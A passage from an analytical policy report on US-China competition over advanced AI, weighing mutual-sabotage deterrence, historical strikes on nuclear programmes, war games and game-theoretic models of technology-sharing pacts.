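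The plan had grown by 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that the two governments would set up a channel for rapid warnings and discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, with talks due that month, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

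Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In late November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The competition over chips continued, and in the week that Bessent announced the understanding, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

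At the start of December, the two governments have an unwritten understanding about military AI and a plan for an alert channel. They have announced no limits on AI development and no inspections. The channel would depend on each government reporting its own incidents, so it would not reveal a secret bid for dominance. It could still prevent some mistakes. For example, if a Chinese training run failed for no obvious reason, then before assuming that the Americans had caused it, Beijing could ask whether American laboratories had seen the same fault.

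## Would the threat be carried out, and would it be obeyed?

Even if Beijing knew for certain that an American laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion, it would have to decide whether to attack, and Washington would then have to decide whether to stop the project. Delaney put the chance of each step at about 60% and collected the strongest arguments on both sides. Most of them apply equally if China leads and the United States is tempted to attack, a case that an American think tank examined in August 2026.

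### Reasons to attack and reasons to hold back

China's main reason to attack would be distrust of the United States. Delaney points out that the United States has sometimes tried to replace governments it thought were challenging its core interests, and that most countries will take large risks to protect their independence. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was months away from superintelligence, they would have to consider what it would do to them afterwards.

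The United States might not use its advantage against China at all. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which the United States could win any contest with China, from an overwhelming one, with which it could win with almost no losses. An American government with only a decisive advantage might still lose a city to a surviving missile, and a confrontation would use up resources that it could put into a booming economy. It might prefer to trade with China. But Chinese leaders who relied on this would be risking their country, because a later president could decide differently.

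The main reason not to carry out the threat is fear of escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major wars with each other. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant only to delay a training run could look like the start of a much larger conflict.

Missile strikes on the American mainland would be especially dangerous for China. The missiles that can reach it from Chinese territory, such as the DF-41 and DF-5B, were built to carry nuclear warheads. If China fitted some of them with conventional warheads, American officers watching a launch could not reliably tell, and they would have less than half an hour to decide what to do. The United States could hit Chinese data centres with conventional cruise missiles from bombers, ships and submarines, so its threat of a non-nuclear strike is more credible than China's.

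China might rely on people already in the United States instead. Delaney suggests that it could secretly hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up data centres, and he also lists repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers. Ukraine has shown that such an operation can reach targets deep inside a nuclear power. In June 2025 it launched drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, and destroyed or damaged a number of bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the two countries were already at war. Delaney thinks that Chinese attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

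Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in a 2025 essay for RAND that the threat behind MAIM was not believable. They said that there were too many targets, that intelligence on a rival's progress would be too poor to justify a war, and that no obvious moment would call for an attack. They also feared that governments would watch each other with something close to paranoia, and Mazarr quotes their warning that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

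These two complaints can both be right at different times, although they seem to conflict, since a threat that nobody believes should not make anyone paranoid. In a calm year Washington might dismiss the threat and carry on racing, and in a crisis Beijing might panic and attack anyway. The threat would then be a weak deterrent that still carried a real danger of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja give good reason to expect that governments would carry out the mildest attacks. Spying on a rival's AI laboratories and preparing to disrupt its data centres is already the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands, which do such things even when the stakes are low. A government could have the tools ready without a new doctrine or much foresight about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging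 its rivals or stealing their best models.

Quiet sabotage by a frightened state is therefore plausible, and much more so than a Chinese missile strike on the American mainland in peacetime.

### If only missiles were left

The contrast explains why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about AI projects becoming too secure to sabotage. If hackers and infiltrators could no longer do any damage, a state would have to choose between using missiles and doing nothing. Their paper, *Against racing to AGI*, still presents carefully designed threats, along with cooperation, as a possible alternative to a race.

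Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would try covert sabotage with a probability of 80%, and that sabotage would stop the project 60% of the time. If the project was still running afterwards, China would fire missiles with a probability of 20%, and they would work 80% of the time. The chance that China stops the project is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.52 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.56,

where 0.52 is the chance that the project is still running when China considers missiles. China fires them in about 10% of cases.

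Now suppose that better security makes covert sabotage useless. The chance that China fires missiles doubles to 20%, but the chance of stopping the project falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The American government then has less reason to expect that anyone will stop the project, even though a missile attack is more likely.

China might become more reluctant to fire once missiles were its only option. If it fired only 10% of the time, there would be no more missile attacks than before, but the chance of stopping the project would drop to 8%, which is almost no deterrent.

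Covert sabotage would probably not disappear completely. Good computer security does not stop someone from cutting a cable or damaging a substation, and a site that draws hundreds of megawatts has much equipment outside its fence. But physical sabotage is more likely than hacking to kill people and easier to recognise as an attack, so the danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe would remain in a milder form.

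### Why stop, if stopping costs the same?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a sharper objection in their RAND essay. A threatened state loses its AI programme if it gives way, and also if it refuses and its rival attacks. They write that halting would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack." The state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

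A small extension of the earlier calculation shows when this is true. As before, a bid for dominance costs *C*, success is worth *V*, and rivals stop the project with probability *s*. Let *L* be any further harm that the attack does, beyond ending the project, and let *A* be whatever the state gains by holding back. It will race if

(1 − *s*)*V* − *C* − *sL* > *A*.

The RAND objection amounts to setting *L* and *A* to zero. Suppose dominance is worth 20, the attempt costs 1 and rivals block it 90% of the time. Racing then has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, while giving up the race is worth 0, so the state races even though it will probably fail.

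The rival can change the state's mind either by threatening extra harm or by offering something in return for stopping. With the threat, if *L* is 2, racing is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the state does better to stop. An offer works if it is worth more than 1.

Extra harm is punishment rather than denial, and it makes escalation more likely. MIRI's David Abecassis expects MAIM to drift toward punishment, because he doubts that delay alone would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world or feared being dominated. Pairing the threat with an offer of mutual restraint is safer. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably also agree to restrain its own in exchange for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, he expects the United States would probably escalate.

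Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. They would tie the threat to especially dangerous methods such as an intelligence recursion, so a state could avoid the attack by choosing slower and safer ones. This is a fair correction to the RAND objection, in which giving way means losing the whole programme. A government that gave up only intelligence recursion would keep its chatbots, its coding assistants and most of its AI industry.

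They add that a state which insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If protection took a fifth of the budget and progress slowed in proportion, a year's work would take 15 months (12 / 0.8).

This defence claims less than *Superintelligence Strategy* did. The paper promised a standoff in which no state would dare to bid for dominance, whereas here a state still bids, only more slowly and perhaps more carefully. Hendrycks and Khoja do say they doubt any state would race at all costs in the face of the responses they describe. The argument about safer methods also works only if those methods exist. If a recursion turned out to be the only fast way to superintelligence, a state that gave it up would lose most of what it hoped to gain.

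### Temperament and politics

Leaders do not always choose the option with the highest expected value. Abecassis points out that governments are often averse to risk, so the near-certain loss of a huge investment might deter one even when the expected value favored the gamble. But fear of falling permanently under a rival's control could make the same leaders accept risks they would normally refuse. He also thinks that neither the United States nor China is content enough with the present balance to settle for second place.

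American public opinion gives some reason to expect restraint. Delaney argues that most Americans care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance through AI, and that a settlement in which both countries survived as major powers would satisfy most American goals. But hawks in Washington would call a slowdown under threat a surrender.

A president could avoid appearing to give in by announcing that the country was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. This would be easier after secret sabotage, if the government knew who had spoiled a training run and the public did not. The president would not have that excuse after a missile strike.

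Washington might also think that Beijing was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has a long history of issuing final warnings and then doing little. A few mild attacks would be more convincing than another warning, and would still leave time for talks before anything worse happened.

### Threatening a government that does not run the laboratories

So far this report has treated the racing state as a single decision-maker. In the United States, however, private companies choose what to train and when. A threat made to the president can stop training only if it changes what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do.

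Abecassis thinks that private ownership could make a government less likely to intervene. The government can let companies press ahead without deciding to race, and it may fear that interfering would ruin any chance it has of winning. Delaney expects the American government to take more control once attacks begin. That seems likely, but the government might well use that control to speed up the work.

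Competition between companies also protects the country. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one, and Chinese sabotage sets the leader back six months. The United States loses only two months, because the second company takes the lead. To set the whole country back six months, China would have to hit every American company less than six months behind the leader, and Mazarr's doubts about striking hundreds of targets would then apply more strongly.

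But a company may be easier to frighten than a government. It has no missiles to retaliate with, and its lenders and insurers can withdraw from a threatened site. If Iran's threat is part of why OpenAI has not signed its lease in the Gulf, a much weaker state has already influenced an American AI company without attacking the building. OpenAI could build elsewhere, but a threat against every large site in the United States would leave the companies with nowhere to go, and they would probably turn to their government for protection.

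### An American proposal and the Chinese response

Abecassis asked in 2025 why the United States and China were not already threatening each other's AI projects, apart from using export controls. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who worked on national security in the Obama administration, discussed such threats openly in *Superpowers and AGI*. The paper, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI might increase or reduce the power and influence of the United States and China.

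Stokes discusses attack for the case where China is about to reach AGI first, or has just done so, perhaps through a surprise breakthrough. He wants the American government to study how it could respond with diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes, including strikes before China reaches AGI. One option is to steal the Chinese technology, which he considers justified by China's own alleged thefts, though he notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to collect technological secrets.

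Another option is sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation." According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, his reason is that states already accept cyberattacks, to some extent, as short of war. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option, and says bombing Chinese data centres would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed.

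Stokes asked that agencies work out in advance what intelligence would justify an attack, which sites they would hit and with which weapons. This is more limited than the recommendation to bomb that TechRadar's headline suggests. Still, a government with such plans could carry out its threat more quickly, and others would have more reason to believe it.

William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them one day. Dir.bg points out that Stokes does not examine how China would probably respond. He acknowledges the danger of escalation, but a plan to compel China to give up AGI needs some account of why China would give it up after the bombing rather than fight or start again.

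The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied in September. Its editorial said talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed that CNAS has close ties to the American government, and that ideas from such think tanks can become policy when their authors return to office. It added that because China and the United States are both nuclear powers, the meaning of such a strike needed no explanation, and that China would not let "this fantasy succeed."

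The editorial also warned that the world's digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids could be declared a strategic threat, and it called for open cooperation on AI. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) objected that the report used a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian sites, which would lead directly from technological competition to armed conflict.

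Neither article says what China would do in return. The reference to nuclear weapons hints at nuclear retaliation without promising it, as such statements usually do. Both articles treat data centres as civilian property, which is more useful evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but no such change had appeared in the Chinese press by September 2026. An attack that an American planner regarded as limited self-defence could look to Beijing like an unprovoked assault on China.

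Chinese specialists seem less alarmed about the race than these articles might suggest. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on Chinese official thinking, the country's experts do not expect China to face a severe strategic disadvantage soon. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and they think open models, though weaker, could win China lasting influence abroad. Mazarr is an American analyst summarizing other people's reports, and he wrote before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. If his summary is still accurate, China has little reason to attack American AI now or to expect an American attack on its own AI.

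### Programmes that survived a threat

States have considered destroying each other's nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and their decisions give some idea of when they carry out such threats. The American deliberations about China in 1963 and 1964 are the closest in scale to a decision about attacking a rival's AI. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Khrushchev about joint action to stop the Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the following spring concluded that a Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

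American intelligence also misjudged China's nuclear programme. In August 1964 analysts thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year, partly because they expected a plutonium bomb and doubted that China had made enough plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb in October. The United States had chosen not to attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet, because it judged that it could tolerate the result. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would be less likely to reach the same conclusion.

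Five years later the Soviet Union came closer to attacking. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities. By then China had a small arsenal but few ways of delivering it. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October. That month they agreed to resume border talks, but they did not give up their nuclear weapons.

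This may be the best precedent for a threat against a nuclear power's most important technology, and the threat partly worked. But the Soviet leaders wanted concessions on the border, which China could make without giving up the weapons that protected the country. A demand to abandon those weapons would have been much harder to accept.

### Programmes that were attacked

Israel destroyed the unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back directly. But it moved its nuclear work to secret sites, switched from reactors to enriching uranium, and expanded the effort from a few hundred people to several thousand. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Historians still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because the reactor was poorly suited to making one and French technicians and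 international inspectors were watching it.

An attack can even bring a weapon closer if the victim works much harder afterwards. Suppose that a project has *W* months of work left, an attack costs *d* months in repairs, and the victim then works *r* times as fast. The net delay is

*d* − *W*(1 − 1/*r*).

A victim with 60 months of work left and 24 months of repairs loses only 4 months if it works one and a half times as fast, because the faster pace saves 20 months. If it works twice as fast, it finishes six months earlier than it would have without the attack. American AI companies already spend so much that doubling their effort would be harder for them than it was for Iraq, although a government at war could give them land, electricity and permits much more quickly.

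Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, more closely resembled the sabotage of a training run. It made uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran spin at destructive speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers exposed it in 2010. Abecassis puts the damage at about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium.

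Retaliation was limited. In the following years hackers linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Many analysts regard these attacks as revenge for Stuxnet, though that is hard to prove. The episode supports Stokes's view that cyber sabotage might not provoke a large response, at least when the victim is much weaker than the attacker.

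Iran gave way only when it received something in return. Under a 2015 agreement, it accepted limits on uranium enrichment and close inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond those limits. In terms of the formula above, the agreement made *A* large enough for Iran to stop, and the American withdrawal made it small again.

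In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed leading nuclear scientists, and the United States followed with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. American estimates of how long the attacks set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but only a small salvo, clearly signalled in advance, at an American air base in Qatar. It then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where it kept roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

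The loss of the inspectors may be the most troubling part for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American action against Iran, and hope that threats of sabotage will lead to greater openness. But the bombing in Iran made it harder for outsiders to see what was left.

It did not settle the conflict either. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, longer campaign, making this the one modern case in which states have used repeated force against a weapons programme. Iran hit back harder this time. It bombed targets including the Amazon data centres in the Gulf, which The Intercept (2026) describes as a new form of counterattack.

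### How far the precedents reach

Countries with nuclear weapons bombed Iraq and Iran, which had none. Israeli or American leaders could expect missiles, terrorism or higher oil prices in response, but not the loss of several cities. The two countries that might sabotage each other's AI could each destroy several of the other's cities. Of the targets discussed here, only China in 1969 already had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack it.

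American AI is a large commercial industry, unlike any of these targets. Osirak was a single reactor, and Iran enriched uranium at a handful of sites that served no ordinary customers. American AI runs in many data centres owned by competing companies and used by banks, hospitals and foreign businesses. An attack would hurt people in many countries, possibly including the attacker's own exporters, and the victim would have far more money and skill to rebuild than Iraq or Iran had.

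AI is an easier target than nuclear facilities in one respect. Iraq and Iran hid their later nuclear work underground or in unmarked buildings, while the largest AI sites are visible from space and hard to bury. An attacker could therefore find the chips more easily, but not copies of the model weights.

The precedents suggest that a state will use covert sabotage fairly readily, but will openly bomb a rival only when that rival cannot threaten its survival. If that pattern holds, the United States and China would hack each other's AI projects but not bomb them. Superintelligence might lead them to act differently, because no government in these cases believed that it was about to lose everything.

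### Playing out the crisis

War games let people act out decisions that no government has yet faced. Abecassis drew on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The second shares its name with a detailed scenario by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China race for AGI. Abecassis does not give the number of games or describe the players.

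The sabotage in these games usually slowed both sides without stopping either, so the players were willing to carry out the threat but not to obey it. The resulting dynamic resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's model, and Abecassis calls it stable, which is mildly encouraging. But the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite regularly led to direct military conflict. Different rules or players could explain the difference.

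*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises called Day After AGI. Participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for American security or the economy and a sign that AI has reached a new stage. Someone playing the National Security Advisor then leads them through what it means. In Two Moonshots, the scenario for this series, they discuss how Washington should prepare and respond. The format is well suited to studying whether American officials would recognise a threat and how they would argue about it. It is less suited to predicting whether China would attack, which would need a separate Chinese team that was free to attack.

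Even a well-designed game has to be played many times before it can say much about rare disasters. If ten independent games all ended without a nuclear war, the true chance of one could still be as high as 26% per game, because ten peaceful results would then happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A hundred peaceful games would lower that ceiling to about 3%. Players also know that they can't start a real war, whereas a president deciding whether to bomb a data centre in China, or to keep one running under threat, would have to consider that risk.

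## Can sharing technology remove the motive to strike?

A leading country that fears an attack on its AI projects can protect them or threaten retaliation. It can also share some of its technology, so that its rival loses less by leaving the projects alone. The nuclear powers tried versions of this from 1946 onwards, and several writers have proposed it for AI.

Different kinds of sharing address different reasons for attacking. Sharing capability, meaning models, chips or research methods, reduces the shift in power that makes a declining state want to fight while it still can. Sharing safety techniques helps the rival's laboratories keep control of their AI, which can reassure a state that fears an accident abroad, but not one that expects its rival to control superintelligence perfectly and use it for conquest. Sharing information about progress makes a state less likely to attack an ordinary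 project by mistake, but it cannot reassure a state whose rival really is about to win.

Benefits such as money, medicines or access to a model make losing the race less painful. In Abraham and colleagues' model, raising the loser's payoff from 20 to 70 was enough to make mutual caution stable. But a country that receives only benefits stays weak and depends on the leader's goodwill for them. If Chinese hospitals rented an American model over the internet, Washington could switch it off. A copy of the weights on Chinese chips would give China a capability that nobody could take back.

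### How much would the leader have to share?

In the earlier example of shifting power, superintelligence cuts the weaker state's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1. The weaker state attacks, because fighting now is worth 0.35 and the leader would later concede at most 0.25. Suppose the leader shares enough capability that the chance falls only to 0.3. A later war would then be worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to the leader, so it could rationally concede up to

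1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

This is more than 0.35, so there is now a peaceful division that the weaker state prefers to an attack.

However, the leader may not offer it. After the shift, a war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to the weaker state, so it would accept an offer of 0.2. If it foresees such an offer, it will attack now. Peace requires it to expect at least 0.35, which is two-thirds of the way from the worst offer it would accept (0.15) to the best the leader could rationally make (0.45). The weaker state needs less trust in the leader if the leader shares more capability. If sharing kept the weaker state's chance of winning at 0.4, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.55, and 0.35 would be only a third of the way up. If its chance did not fall at all, it would have no reason to attack, even if it expected the lowest offer it would accept.

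Sharing costs the leader something, so it also has to think that an attack is likely. If it shares and concedes 0.35, it keeps 0.65. If it shares nothing and nobody attacks, it can eventually take everything, because a war would by then be worth less than nothing to its rival. If the rival attacks in time and the attack works, the leader gets 0.35. When the chance of such an attack is *a*, keeping the technology is worth

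(1 − *a*) + 0.35*a* = 1 − 0.65*a*,

and sharing is better only if *a* is above about 54%. A government that agrees with Rendall and colleagues that a preventive war over AI is doubtful would put *a* much lower and share nothing. The threat of sabotage may therefore be one of the few things that could persuade a leader to share.

### A pact between a leader and a laggard

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when a bargain of this kind could hold with no authority to enforce it. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not diverting it to make bombs.

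In the model, two countries decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both countries. Any discovery might complete transformative AI and end the race, but nobody knows in advance which one will. The winner then gains in every later period and the loser suffers. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The two countries split the benefit of whatever both know, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of what it alone knows.

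Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader never hands over the final discovery. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the pact ends for good and both countries race.

The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is certain to finish first. Because only one country experiments, both face half as many accidents in each period.

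The constant gap between the leader and the laggard enforces the pact. After years of sharing, the laggard is as close behind as it was at the start, so its threat to resume racing is just as serious and the leader still has a reason to keep sharing.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laggard has a 30% chance of winning if it races today, but only a 5% chance after five years without research. Ignoring accidents, a leader that values victory at 100 would pay up to 30 to prevent a race today, but only up to 5 to prevent one five years from now. The laggard expects the payments to shrink, so it plans to start racing before its chance gets too small. The leader foresees this and stops paying sooner, which gives the laggard a reason to leave the deal even sooner, until no deal is left. A single large payment at the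 start would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Stafford and Trager also found cases in which payments work but technology sharing does not. Payments tend to fail when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off.

### Keeping the pact without inspectors

The basic model assumes that each country can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager then tried two versions in which one country cannot.

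In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't use much of what it finds openly without being discovered, and an accident would also expose it. If the breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are frequent or severe, secret research isn't worth the expense and risk, because the leader keeps sharing its older discoveries for free. The leader can then share safely without inspections. Under other conditions the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share at all.

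In the other version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has made a new one. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may eventually run out of discoveries to share. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal then collapses even if neither side has cheated.

In each version, only one of the two countries cannot see the other's research. The results do not show that a pact would survive if neither could, which is closer to the situation between Washington and Beijing.

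### Why the gap matters

If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race, sometimes without any deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the benefits are larger, the laggard does research no matter how far behind it is, and a pact may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

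In one of their examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is two discoveries, both countries prefer the pact. If it is three or more, the leader prefers to race, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In that example, whichever side loses the race suffers a loss of 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loss to 1, the laggard would accept a pact whatever the gap, but the leader would never share its technology because it had less to fear from losing.

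If the everyday benefits are very large, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows a pact. This may be the most worrying result for AI, since companies already earn a great deal from ordinary AI systems, and a laggard would be giving up research that pays for itself. No one can say how many of the model's discoveries correspond to a three-month lead, so the model cannot be used to judge whether the gap between the United States and China would allow a pact.

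The model also leaves out sabotage, which Stafford and Trager mention as a subject for later work. A laggard that could sabotage the leader might get better terms early in the race. Near the end, the pact would have little left to offer it. In the example above, the leader has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The pact therefore lasts

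1 / (0.4 × 0.1) = 25

periods on average. If each discovery had a 50% chance of being the breakthrough, the average would be five. The laggard would then be giving up its last chance to strike in return for a few more of the leader's old discoveries. A pact that removes the motive to race can still leave a motive to attack, because it ends with the leader in sole possession of what the laggard feared.

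### Knowing where a rival stands

Sharing information has mixed effects even if both states tell the truth. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states that each divide their effort between performance and safety. The state that wins the race deploys the technology, and if it has neglected safety, the resulting disaster may hurt both.

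The answer depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. In their formula, a state with a performance lead of *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. In the second case a small gain in performance is worth a great deal, so both states are more willing to cut safety to get it.

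If two states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from recklessness and the leader has room to be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part in the result, so open information then makes a disaster less likely than secrecy does. In very decisive races, secrecy is safer. In the main example, the switch comes when *m* is about 6.

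The second effect can be severe in an extreme case, where the better performer always wins and enmity between the states is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A leader with a capability lead of 0.45 then accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one with a lead of only 0.09 accepts a 90% chance. Sharing some capability would make the shift in power smaller, but it could also narrow the lead and make an accident more likely.

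Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Americans built more than a thousand by 1965. If they had known the real numbers earlier, they might have felt less need to hurry.

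Openness had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch showed that the two countries were close in capability, and the United States rushed to launch its own four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

These cases fit the theory less well than they seem to. Sputnik's rocket was a modified long-range missile, so the launch that revealed the Soviet position in space also helped convince Americans that they were behind in missiles. South Africa's neighbours could hardly have raced against it even if they had known.

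The disasters in this model are accidents, whereas attacks depend more on timing, as Tan's argument about monitoring suggested. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's work on states that arm in secret, which found that preventive war depends more on how soon the programme seems likely to finish than on whether it exists. A channel for exchanging information would probably do most good if governments opened it early and agreed on how to respond to alarming news before any arrived.

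### Offers from the nuclear age

The United States made its first large offer to share nuclear technology in June 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. No country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs first and setting up controls afterwards.

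Baruch's plan required the laggard, the Soviet Union, to stop its research and open its territory while the leader, the United States, still had its weapons. The Soviet Union would then have been unable to threaten to resume racing, and in Stafford and Trager's model that threat makes the leader keep its promises. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and tested a bomb in 1949. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, since in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb.

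In December 1953 Eisenhower made a more limited offer, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. The offer led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957, but it also showed how shared technology can arm the recipient. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

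The main historical case in Stafford and Trager's paper is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and offered help of this kind in exchange for a commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The original American and Soviet draft only prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected that this would make their inferior position permanent. From 1967 the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology, partly because several of the objectors could have built a bomb within about a decade. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers, but there are now only nine.

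The treaty's success is hard to attribute to technology sharing alone, because many signatories also had allies who promised to defend them with nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge research suggesting that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to pursue a bomb, though one of those studies found that joining the treaty makes them less likely to do so. They also accept that a small country under an ally's protection will take risks that a major power would not. China has no such protector, and its position on AI would be closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946 than to Egypt's in 1968.

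### Sharing a shield

At the 1985 Geneva summit, President Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned defence against nuclear missiles, with the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, Mikhail Gorbachev did not find the offer credible and feared that the system would give the United States a first-strike advantage. At their next summit, in Reykjavik, he said that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

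Reagan was offering something that did not exist yet, and the United States would have had to deliver it when it least needed Soviet goodwill. An American promise to share superintelligence would have the same weakness. Gorbachev's remark also suggests judging such a promise by whether the leading country already shares less important things. The United States restricts its rival's access to chips, so it will find it hard to convince anyone that it intends to give away the AI built with them.

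In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a more refined version of a shared defence, in which weapons have built-in limits that allow their use in response to an attack but never to start one. The owner's rival would not need its own copies of these weapons, but it would have to confirm that nobody could remove the limits and that the owner had no large stock of ordinary weapons elsewhere. A missile that disabled itself on crossing a certain border would be easier to check than one that had to detect whether its owner was under attack.

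### Locks for bombs and brakes for AI

The most successful precedent concerns safety. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks did not make Soviet bombs more powerful, and they also protected the United States, since a rogue Soviet officer could have used a bomb against an American city.

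AI safety techniques are harder to separate from capability, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also makes it more useful, and a government can use the same method to instil its ideology. A test of how well an AI can hack can also be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would be particularly useful to Chinese developers short of chips.

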